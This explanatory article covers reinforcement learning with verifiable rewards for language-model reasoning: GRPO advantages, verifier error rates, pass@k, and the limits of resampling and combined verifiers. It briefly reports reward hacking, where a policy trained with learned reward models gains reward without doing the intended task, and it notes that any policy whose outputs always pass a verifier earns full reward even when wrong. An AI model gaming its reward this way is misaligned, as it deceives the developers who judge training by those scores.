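# How verifier quality limits reinforcement learning for language model reasoning

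## How does reinforcement learning use a verifier?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Since late 2024, AI developers have used this method heavily to improve how language models reason. The model makes many attempts at a problem in mathematics, programming or another field where answers can be right or wrong. A verifier, which may be an ordinary program or a second model, scores each attempt for correctness, and the algorithm makes the accepted attempts more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

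The verifier is the algorithm's only source of information about whether an answer is right. Training therefore makes wrong answers more likely when the verifier accepts them and right answers less likely when it rejects them. How much harm a given mistake does depends on the arithmetic of the update, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

### Sampling, scoring and updating

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 50,000 tokens. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draws are random, asking the same model the same question eight times usually produces eight different responses,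 and some may be right while others are wrong.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, treat the language model as the policy, the prompt plus the tokens so far as the situation, and the next token as the action. The base model is the policy before the training in question begins.

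Training runs in a loop. The model generates several responses to each of many problems, the verifier scores them, and the algorithm updates the model's parameters to make responses like the accepted ones more likely. The updated model then generates the next batch of responses. A long run may repeat the same problems many times.

In the simplest case, the verifier gives a correct response a score of 1 and any other response a score of 0. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, gives two examples. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It works through the addition and puts its final answer in a box. A short program extracts that answer and compares it with the stored answer, 77. In the second, the model must write a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number. The verifier runs the function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10,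 and the reward is 1 if the function returns 0, 1 and 55.

Neither check evaluates the reasoning. A function that returned those three numbers for those three inputs and wrong answers for all others would also earn a reward of 1.

### From rewards to updates

A reward of 1 does not by itself fix how strongly the algorithm should reinforce a response. Success on a problem that the model nearly always solves carries little news, while success on one that it nearly always fails carries a lot. The usual remedy is to compare each reward with a baseline, the reward one would have expected. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline with a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek and their co-authors proposed a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).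 It samples a group of responses to the same problem and uses the group's own average reward as the baseline. The result is the response's advantage:

advantage = (reward of the response − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises the probability of the response and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the advantage's size. When the verifier scores only the final result, every token in the response gets the same advantage. A false step in a response that reaches the right answer is therefore reinforced as much as the sound steps. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and its original form penalizes drifting from a reference copy of the model, but neither constraint depends on whether the verifier was right.

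If the policy gives eight responses to a problem and two are correct, an accurate verifier assigns a reward of 1 to those two and 0 to the other six. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each incorrect one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, and the update makes the correct responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

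If the verifier wrongly accepts one of the six wrong responses, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. All three accepted responses get an advantage of about +1.29, and the other five get about −0.77. The update now reinforces the wrong response as much as each of the two right ones, whose advantage is about a quarter smaller than it was without the error. Some later versions of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages, but the wrong response still gets the same advantage as the right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, observes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

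The opposite mistake is to reject one of the two correct responses. The accepted response then gets about +2.65. The rejected correct response gets −0.38, the same as the six incorrect ones, so training makes a correct solution less likely.

Both cases follow from one formula. If the verifier accepts a share *p* of the group, each accepted response has an advantage of √((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) and each rejected one has −√(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The rarer acceptance is, the more strongly the algorithm reinforces each accepted response. If the policy cannot solve a problem at all and the verifier mistakenly accepts one of eight wrong responses, that response has an advantage of +2.65. This is higher than a correct response's advantage in the original example, and the group contains no correct response to offset it.

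If all eight responses receive the same reward, whether they all failed or all succeeded, the policy learns nothing from the group. Each reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for every response. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Such groups are common even with a perfect verifier. If the policy solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, eight independent attempts will all fail about 92% of the time. If it succeeds in 95% of attempts, about two in three groups will be all correct. Developers try not to spend computation on updates from these groups. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a family of models, explains that the company's software filters them out during training.

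An all-failed group can occur because the verifier rejected correct responses, in which case a better verifier would restore the training signal. It can also occur because the policy produced no correct responses, and then no verifier can help. To see how often the policy fails this way, researchers measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct.

### Two kinds of error, and two kinds of oracle

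A verifier that only accepts or rejects can be wrong in two directions.

| | Verifier accepts (reward 1) | Verifier rejects (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | True positive | False negative: a right answer goes unrewarded |
| Response is incorrect | False positive: a wrong answer earns the reward | True negative |

The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. In the example with one wrong acceptance, the false-positive rate was one in six, or about 17%, and the false-negative rate was zero.

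A low false-positive rate can be misleading on hard problems because it is measured only over incorrect responses. Suppose the policy is right in 10 responses out of 1,000, and the verifier accepts every correct response and 5% of the incorrect ones. The verifier will accept the 10 correct responses and about 50 incorrect ones. About five out of six rewarded responses are wrong, although the verifier has judged more than 95% of all responses correctly.

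Measuring either rate requires knowing which responses were actually correct. The literature calls the source of this knowledge an oracle, but uses the word in two senses. In the strict sense, an oracle is a judge that never errs. In the looser sense, it is a checker that compares each response against a reference answer or test suite. This kind of checker can err. It may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2" because the strings differ. If the reference answer or test suite is itself wrong, the checker will reject correct responses and accept those that share the mistake.

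Gupta and Joshi write that "a verifier is not an oracle", and they distinguish the reward that a designer intends from the reward that the verifier gives. The designer chooses the intended reward, so a lucky guess that matches the answer key is a true positive if the goal is correct final answers but a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning. A judge can therefore be perfect only by a stated definition of correctness. Experimenters who need a perfect judge use a check that they trust more than the verifier under study, such as a much larger set of tests.

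### From human preferences to rules

Language model developers adopted reinforcement learning for a different purpose: to make models follow instructions and give helpful replies, qualities that no simple program can check. OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, established the approach that others followed. The company first trained a model on demonstrations written by people. It then had people compare responses, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which ones they would prefer. Finally, it used PPO to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is a learned estimate of what people prefer.

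Rewarding correct answers was also an old idea, and several groups tried it on language models in 2022 and 2023. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave it its present name in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented set of models and training recipes. They kept the method used to train from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave 10 points for a correct response and none for any other. The training set had roughly 30,000 prompts, which is small by later standards. Half were school and competition mathematics problems with known answers, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program could check.

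According to Lambert's chapter, the team first considered calling the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards". "Verifiable" fitted better because many tasks have no single correct answer. For example, many different programs can compute Fibonacci numbers, and a test suite can check any of them.

Tülu 3 used PPO, while *DeepSeekMath* had used GRPO with a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made the approach famous, combined GRPO with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek trained the experimental model R1-Zero directly from its base model, without human demonstrations. The rewards came from answer checks, test cases for code, and a rule that the response keep its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections. The software sampled 16 responses to each question. During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition,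 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Both teams preferred rules to learned rewards, but for different reasons. Lambert and colleagues found that adding the reward model's scores to the verified reward worked worse than using the verified reward alone, and seemed to add noise. DeepSeek found that neural reward models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy gained reward without doing the intended task. The company still needed these models for general conversation, where rules would not work. In the last stage of training R1, it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

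### The scale of training by late 2026

In early 2025, this kind of training added modestly to the computation needed to build a model. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares the processor time developers used for reinforcement learning with the time they used for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The ratio was about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and more than 170% for Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026. For Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released a month later, Lambert estimates about 400%, based on a guess at the number of processors used in pretraining. Processor time somewhat overstates the shift, because much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating text, which uses the processors less intensively.

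Estimates for the largest companies suggest the same trend. Lambert reproduces figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining grow from 5% of all computing in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a scaling law in which the best share of computation to spend on reinforcement learning grows with the total budget, so there may be good reason for the trend.

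Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week reinforcement learning run on about 10,500 processors, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The developers started with several million checkable tasks and kept nearly one million. They discarded tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model and required "zero noise" in the rewards, which meant clear instructions, a verifier that always gave the same answer the same score, and no way to earn the reward without solving the task. Many of the tasks require the model to run code, and each attempt at one of these needs an isolated computing environment, or sandbox. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those used for evaluations and experiments.

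Individual updates have also grown. R1-Zero learned from 512 responses per update. The larger model in the *MiMo-V2.6* family learned from about 25,000, with 16 responses to each of 1,568 prompts, and the average response was more than 100,000 tokens long. Its reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million, of which 43.8% went on generating responses, 43.5% on updating the model, and 12.7%, roughly $330,000, on grading. Grading had become more elaborate than assigning a 0 or a 1, as Xiaomi also paid for model-based graders to compare responses that had all passed the same tests.

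## What does pass@k reveal, and how much of it can a real verifier recover?

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, so it shows how often the policy has a right answer to learn from. Pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. With a large *k*, pass@k also counts problems that the model solves only once in hundreds of attempts. A person or a training algorithm can use such a rare success only if a verifier can tell it apart from the failures, and a verifier that makes even a few mistakes often fails to do this.

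### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a sample. Generating *k* responses once and checking whether any is correct gives a noisy result, because each problem then scores either 0 or 1. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues gave the estimator that later work has adopted. The researcher generates *n* responses, where *n* is at least *k* and preferably much larger, counts the *c* correct ones, and computes:

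pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong responses. If 2 of 10 responses are correct and *k* is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five responses, and 56 of them include neither correct one. The estimate is 1 − 56 ÷ 252, or about 0.78.

Putting the observed success rate into the first formula underestimates pass@k on average. If the true success rate were 0.2, a set with 2 correct responses in 10 would give exactly the right value, 0.67. But the number of correct responses varies from one set of ten to the next, and over many sets this method would average about 0.59, while the estimator of Chen and colleagues would average 0.67. They used 200 responses per problem to estimate pass@k for *k* up to 100.

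The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and less accurate on average, but pass@100 requires only one of the hundred to be right.

### Why pass@1 and pass@k can rank models differently

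*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) expresses a benchmark's pass@k as the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ over its problems, where *p* is the model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. Pass@k therefore depends on both how many successes a model has and how they are spread across the problems.

A hypothetical model with a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 above 99%. A second model that solves 70% of problems with 90% reliability and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 63%, but its pass@k levels off at 70%. The first model overtakes it at 24 attempts. Someone who needs one reliable answer would choose the second model, but the first would have some correct responses to learn from on every problem.

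Real models' success rates tend to vary widely across problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to 128 problems from the competition mathematics benchmark MATH. The model solved the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

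Training can also move the two measures in opposite directions, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports pass@k at five values of *k* between 1 and 256.

Even a score of zero is hard to interpret. A model that solves a problem in 1.2% of its attempts will fail all 256 attempts about one time in twenty. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) notes that a finite sample cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from a very small one, and therefore measures only whether correct solutions are common enough to appear within a practical number of attempts. This is usually more useful to know for training, since a solution that appears once in a million attempts will almost never earn a reward.

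### Coverage grew, but selection levelled off

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used repeated sampling to measure coverage, the share of a benchmark's problems that a model solves at least once, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, the even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model must fix real bugs in software projects, a DeepSeek model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

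The logarithm of coverage roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts, so coverage kept rising with each doubling of attempts. The chance of failing every attempt on a single problem shrinks exponentially, but coverage grows slowly because the problems vary widely in difficulty. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after *k* attempts would be 1 ÷ (*k* + 1), because the remaining problems are mostly the hardest ones. Iyengar credits Schaeffer and colleagues with this explanation.

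Repeated sampling did not solve every problem. None of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Adding a second model does not always help much either, since models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. In one comparison, mixing the two models raised coverage by 1.6 percentage points. It would have risen by about 5 points if their failures had been independent.

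For programming tasks, Brown and colleagues could run tests to find the successful attempts. For mathematics they had an answer key, but a user with a new problem would not, so they also tried three ways of choosing an answer without one. These were taking the most common final answer, taking the answer that a reward model scored highest, and holding a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest gain from any of the three methods was less than one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

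Voting stalls because it selects the most common answer. If the model gives the right answer in 1% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 30%, further attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win. A reward model could in principle pick out the rare correct response, but the one in this experiment did not. These were 2024 models, and later selection methods recovered more of the coverage. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines this generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the share of problems for which the method selects a correct response.

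### Pass@k assumes an oracle

Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the score that an oracle that already knew the unit tests would achieve by picking the best of *k* responses. In their experiments, a version of Codex solved 37.7% of a set of short programming problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose a response, but only 44.5% when they chose the response with the highest average probability per token under the model.

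A large *k* magnifies the mistakes of any checker used in place of the oracle. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but the checker wrongly accepts 1% of its attempts. The model's apparent pass@1 is only 1%, but its apparent pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

Grading errors can also hide correct solutions. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 grade-school problems within 10,000 attempts, and the answer key was wrong for the remaining problem. The smaller Llama model sometimes gave the key's wrong answer and received credit for it.

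Even with a correct answer key, a model can get credit for a lucky guess. Random guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k comparisons. Guessing is harder when answers are numerical, but it can still succeed. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23%. A model that has learned which answers are typical would do better. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@k approaches 100% as *k* grows for any problem the model has a nonzero chance of answering correctly, so at large *k* it mixes ability with chance.

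How often this happens depends on the problems. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 responses that the answer key had marked correct, all from the small Llama model on grade-school problems. They judged the reasoning sound in 96 and faulty in six, and the other three came from the problem with the wrong key. This suggests that correct answers usually come from sound reasoning on word problems whose answers can be almost any number. The result may not hold for harder competition problems. Also, only 15 of the 105 responses came from problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time, which are the problems that matter most at large *k*.

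### Stricter measures

The simplest precaution is to keep *k* small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32, arguing that at larger values flawed reasoning is too likely to reach the right answer by chance. A small *k* reduces the effect of luck, but it also misses valid solutions that the model rarely produces.

Another option is to require valid reasoning as well as a correct answer. Reading every response is impractical, so Qu proposes checking a random sample of the successful ones and reporting how many succeeded for the wrong reasons, a practice taken from an earlier study by Yue and colleagues. Requiring valid reasoning can lower pass@k sharply on hard problems. If a model answers correctly in 1% of its attempts but only one in ten of those answers comes from valid reasoning, pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%.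 If it answers correctly half the time, with the same one-in-ten rate, pass@256 stays at almost 100%. But someone must judge the reasoning, and that judgment can also be wrong.

*Beyond Pass@k* instead uses measures that combine how many problems a model solves with how reliably it solves them. One such measure is the share of problems on which the model reaches a minimum success rate. In the earlier example, with a minimum of 50%, the weak model scores 0% and its rival 70%. With a minimum of 5%, the weak model scores 100% and its rival still scores 70%.

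Pass@k is a weighted average of this share over every possible minimum success rate. Pass@1 weights all the minimums equally, but at *k* = 256 about 92% of the weight falls on minimums below 1%, so pass@256 barely measures reliability. Requiring a minimum success rate removes most lucky guesses without reading the reasoning, but it also removes the rare, genuine successes that reinforcement learning might amplify. Pass@k with a check on the reasoning is therefore probably better for judging a base model before training.

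### The ceiling on resampling

Outside a benchmark there is no oracle, so a user has to rely on a real verifier. The most direct method, called rejection sampling, is to generate responses until the verifier accepts one. Its accuracy follows from three numbers: the model's single-attempt accuracy *p*, the verifier's true-positive rate *T* (the share of correct responses it accepts) and its false-positive rate *F*.

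On each attempt, the model produces a correct response that the verifier accepts with probability *pT*. It produces a wrong response that the verifier accepts with probability (1 − *p*)*F*. Otherwise the verifier rejects the response and the loop starts again under exactly the same conditions. The response that finally comes out is therefore correct with probability:

*pT* ÷ (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

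With a verifier that accepts 95% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted response is correct is about 83% when *p* is 0.2 and 28% when *p* is 0.02. More computation does not raise this ceiling, since extra attempts only make it more likely that the verifier will accept something. Iyengar shows that if the user stops after *N* attempts, the chance of ending up with a correct response is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that the verifier has accepted at least one attempt.

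| Attempts allowed | *p* = 0.2: pass@k | *p* = 0.2: correct response returned | *p* = 0.02: pass@k | *p* = 0.02: correct response returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 77% | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 83% | 87% | 28% |
| No limit | 100% | 83% | 100% | 28% |

With few attempts, the verifier recovers most of what pass@k promises. With many, it recovers less than a third on the harder problem.

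On the harder problem, false positives lower the ceiling much more than false negatives do. A verifier that accepted every correct response would raise the ceiling only from 28% to 29%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 66%. Reaching 90% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. If the rate were zero, as with a sound proof checker, the ceiling would be 100%, and false negatives would only add to the number of attempts needed.

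False negatives matter when attempts are scarce. Iyengar studied a verifier for software fixes on SWE-bench Verified. With a single attempt per problem, discarding fixes that the verifier scored below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes were correct and there was no second attempt to replace them.

### Weaker models have lower ceilings

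The formula implies that a weak model cannot catch up with a strong one by sampling more if the strong model's single-attempt accuracy is above the weak model's ceiling. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) looked for real cases of this on two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each benchmark has a small set of original tests, which they used as the verifier, and a much larger set that other researchers added later, which they used as the oracle.

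Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to fail the extended ones. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not have matched the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model. The extended tests may also miss faults, in which case the models' true accuracy ceilings are even lower.

Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite pattern in the same kind of data. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the false-positive rate rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The findings are compatible because the false-positive rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, whereas the earlier measure is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a strong model writes 10 wrong programs in 100 and the tests accept three of them. The false-positive rate is 30%, but only 3 of the 93 accepted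 programs are wrong. If a weak model writes 90 wrong programs in 100 and the tests accept nine of them, the false-positive rate is 10%, but 9 of the 19 accepted programs are wrong.

A strong model's wrong programs are presumably closer to being right and so harder to catch. As the policy improves in training, a false-positive rate measured on its early responses may therefore underestimate the rate on later ones. Resetting the threshold may be enough to fix this for a verifier that gives scores, but a fixed set of tests has no threshold to reset. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker Llama model and found that the stronger one's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often with 16 of 19 reward models. The pattern disappeared once each threshold was reset so that the verifier accepted 90% of each model's correct answers.

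#### When further attempts do harm

In the formula, extra attempts are useless once the verifier has accepted something, but they never lower the chance of a correct result. They can still do harm if a wrong response is worse than none, as it is when faulty code goes into use. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the original tests, and gave zero when nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

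When a verifier rejects a program, the task is more likely to be a hard one. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% success rate, and 42% as hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, the tests have a 56% chance of accepting a correct program and an 11% chance of accepting a wrong one. If they reject that attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. After two rejections, the third attempt is more likely to produce a wrong program that the tests accept (21%) than a correct one (15%). With a penalty of 1 for accepting a wrong program, the user should give up at that point.

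The best limit on attempts depends on the model and on the penalty for accepting a wrong answer, and no single penalty suits every use. For some models, such as Code Llama, wrong acceptances increased slowly with the number of attempts, and the best limit was much higher when the penalty was small.

### Verifiers that give scores

Many learned verifiers return a score, and the user sets the threshold for accepting a response. A higher threshold rejects more wrong responses but also more correct ones. The verifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given problem, this curve and the model's single-attempt accuracy fully determine the accuracy of rejection sampling.

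One might hope to escape the ceiling by making the threshold ever stricter. This works only if the verifier's very highest scores go to correct responses alone. Otherwise both rates shrink towards zero together, and what counts is the slope of the curve at that end, *T′*(0). The slope compares how often correct and wrong responses get the very highest scores. The limit is the same formula as before with the slope in place of *T* ÷ *F*:

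*p* × *T′*(0) ÷ (*p* × *T′*(0) + 1 − *p*)

With a slope of 19, the limits are again 83% for *p* = 0.2 and 28% for *p* = 0.02, even with unlimited attempts.

Best-of-*N*, a common alternative to rejection sampling, generates a fixed number of responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues proved that it approaches the same limit as rejection sampling. For an equal average number of attempts, rejection sampling does at least as well if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that stricter thresholds always improve the ratio of correct to wrong acceptances. Best-of-*N* is still easier to run, because the number of attempts is known in advance and they can run in parallel.

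Accuracy with few attempts does not indicate the limit, because it depends on the opposite end of the curve, where the verifier discards only the worst responses. A verifier may be good at spotting obvious mistakes but poor at telling an excellent response from a plausible wrong one. When Dorner and colleagues used several models to score a small Qwen model's answers to one grade-school problem, the best-of-*N* results were almost identical up to three attempts and then diverged. Over the full set of grade-school problems, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well at first, but a gap opened as the number of attempts grew.

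*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds the model's coverage to this analysis and shows that coverage and the ROC curve together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

### Combining verifiers

Combining several verifiers that make different mistakes might raise the ceiling set by any one verifier's mistakes. To build a system called Weaver on this idea, Saad-Falcon and colleagues assembled 33 reward models and language models prompted to act as judges, each with between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Some were much better than others, so a plain average wasted information. Weighting the verifiers by their accuracy selected correct responses up to 11.2 percentage points more often than averaging them equally.

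Learning those weights normally requires many responses labeled correct or incorrect. Weaver mostly avoids this by using how often the verifiers agree. It assumes that, once a response's correctness is known, one verifier's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Any agreement beyond chance must then come from the verifiers' ability to detect correctness. Each pair's agreement rate gives an equation for their accuracies, and with enough pairs Weaver can solve for all of them. It also needs the overall share of correct responses, which the researchers estimated from labels for 1% of the test problems.

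With Llama 3.3 70B producing the responses, Weaver averaged 87.7% on several reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, about the level of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Running 33 verifiers on every response takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a single 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. This model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

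The weak point of this approach is that it treats agreement among verifiers as a sign of accuracy, when a plausible wrong answer may fool many of them at once. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight judges in Weaver's published data on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that a third of all wrong answers had each been accepted by at least six of the judges.

On those problems, choosing the response with the highest Weaver score still gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% for selection by the judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the same method was correct only about 43% of the time, less than a single call to one judge (46% to 49%). Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported gains on GPQA Diamond, a subset of that benchmark, and Iyengar used responses from a slightly older Llama model, so the results do not directly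 contradict each other. They do suggest that a combination of verifiers that works on one benchmark needs testing before use on another.

#### Asking again

An easier way to improve a verdict is to ask for it several times and take the majority. Voting makes the more likely verdict even more likely, so it helps when most calls would reject a wrong answer and hurts when the answer is convincing enough that most would accept it. If each call has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer, the majority of nine independent calls will accept it only about 10% of the time. If each call has a 60% chance, the majority will accept it about 73% of the time.

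The majority also accepts more of the correct answers, so a rise in false positives does not by itself mean that the ceiling has fallen. Iyengar proved the exact condition. Let *T*₁ and *F*₁ be the true-positive and false-positive rates with one call, and *T*ₘ and *F*ₘ the rates for the majority of *m* calls. Repeated verification lowers the ceiling exactly when

*F*ₘ ÷ *F*₁ > *T*ₘ ÷ *T*₁

In other words, it does harm if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

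Both outcomes occur with real judges. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems, but its average barely moved, and the final success rate changed by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, the same increase in calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct answers by 7%. The ceiling rose on 86% of problems, and the success rate rose by 4.8 points with 64 responses to choose from.

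A developer can therefore label a small sample of responses and measure both factors before adding more verification. Iyengar used such samples to decide how to divide a fixed budget among models, attempts and verifier calls. The best version of the method came within 0.65 points of the best division in hindsight in each setting. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of it in at least one setting.

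### From selection to training

The ceiling on resampling may also apply to reinforcement learning. Dorner and colleagues considered training that maximizes the verifier's accept-or-reject reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. They proved that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches rejection sampling, which gives only responses that the verifier accepts, in the same proportions as the base model did. Its single-attempt accuracy then approaches the same ceiling, which is 28% in the harder example.

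With a perfect verifier, this policy would always correctly answer any problem that the base model ever solves, but it would have no correct response to reproduce for the other problems.

The proof concerns the ideal policy for a single problem. A real training run makes a limited number of updates on many problems at once, and what the policy learns on one problem can change its responses to another, so the trained policy may end up above or below the ceiling. Even as the penalty shrinks toward zero, it keeps the accepted responses in their original proportions. Without it, any policy whose responses always pass the verifier earns the full reward, even if all its responses are wrong.

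## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Reinforcement learning can raise single-attempt accuracy by making correct solutions that the base model sometimes produced more frequent, or by training the model to solve problems that the base model almost never solved. If training does only the first, even a perfect verifier can at best raise pass@1 to the base model's pass@k. Further progress would have to come from pretraining, or from solutions written by people or stronger models. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which of the two happens, mostly by comparing pass@k before and after training.

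### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for many models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Most of their mathematical tests used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The open project SimpleRLZoo had trained these models with GRPO on school and competition problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at *k* = 128.

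The curves crossed in the same way for programming and for mathematics problems with images. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Both can happen because training affects success rates differently from problem to problem. After training, the number of Minerva problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved nearly every time went up, but so did the number it never solved.

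Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with success rates below 5%. On a grade-school benchmark, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one response reasoned correctly. The same was true of five out of six problems on AIME 2024, excluding one unclear case. The base model therefore solved most of these problems through correct reasoning, though six competition problems are a small sample.

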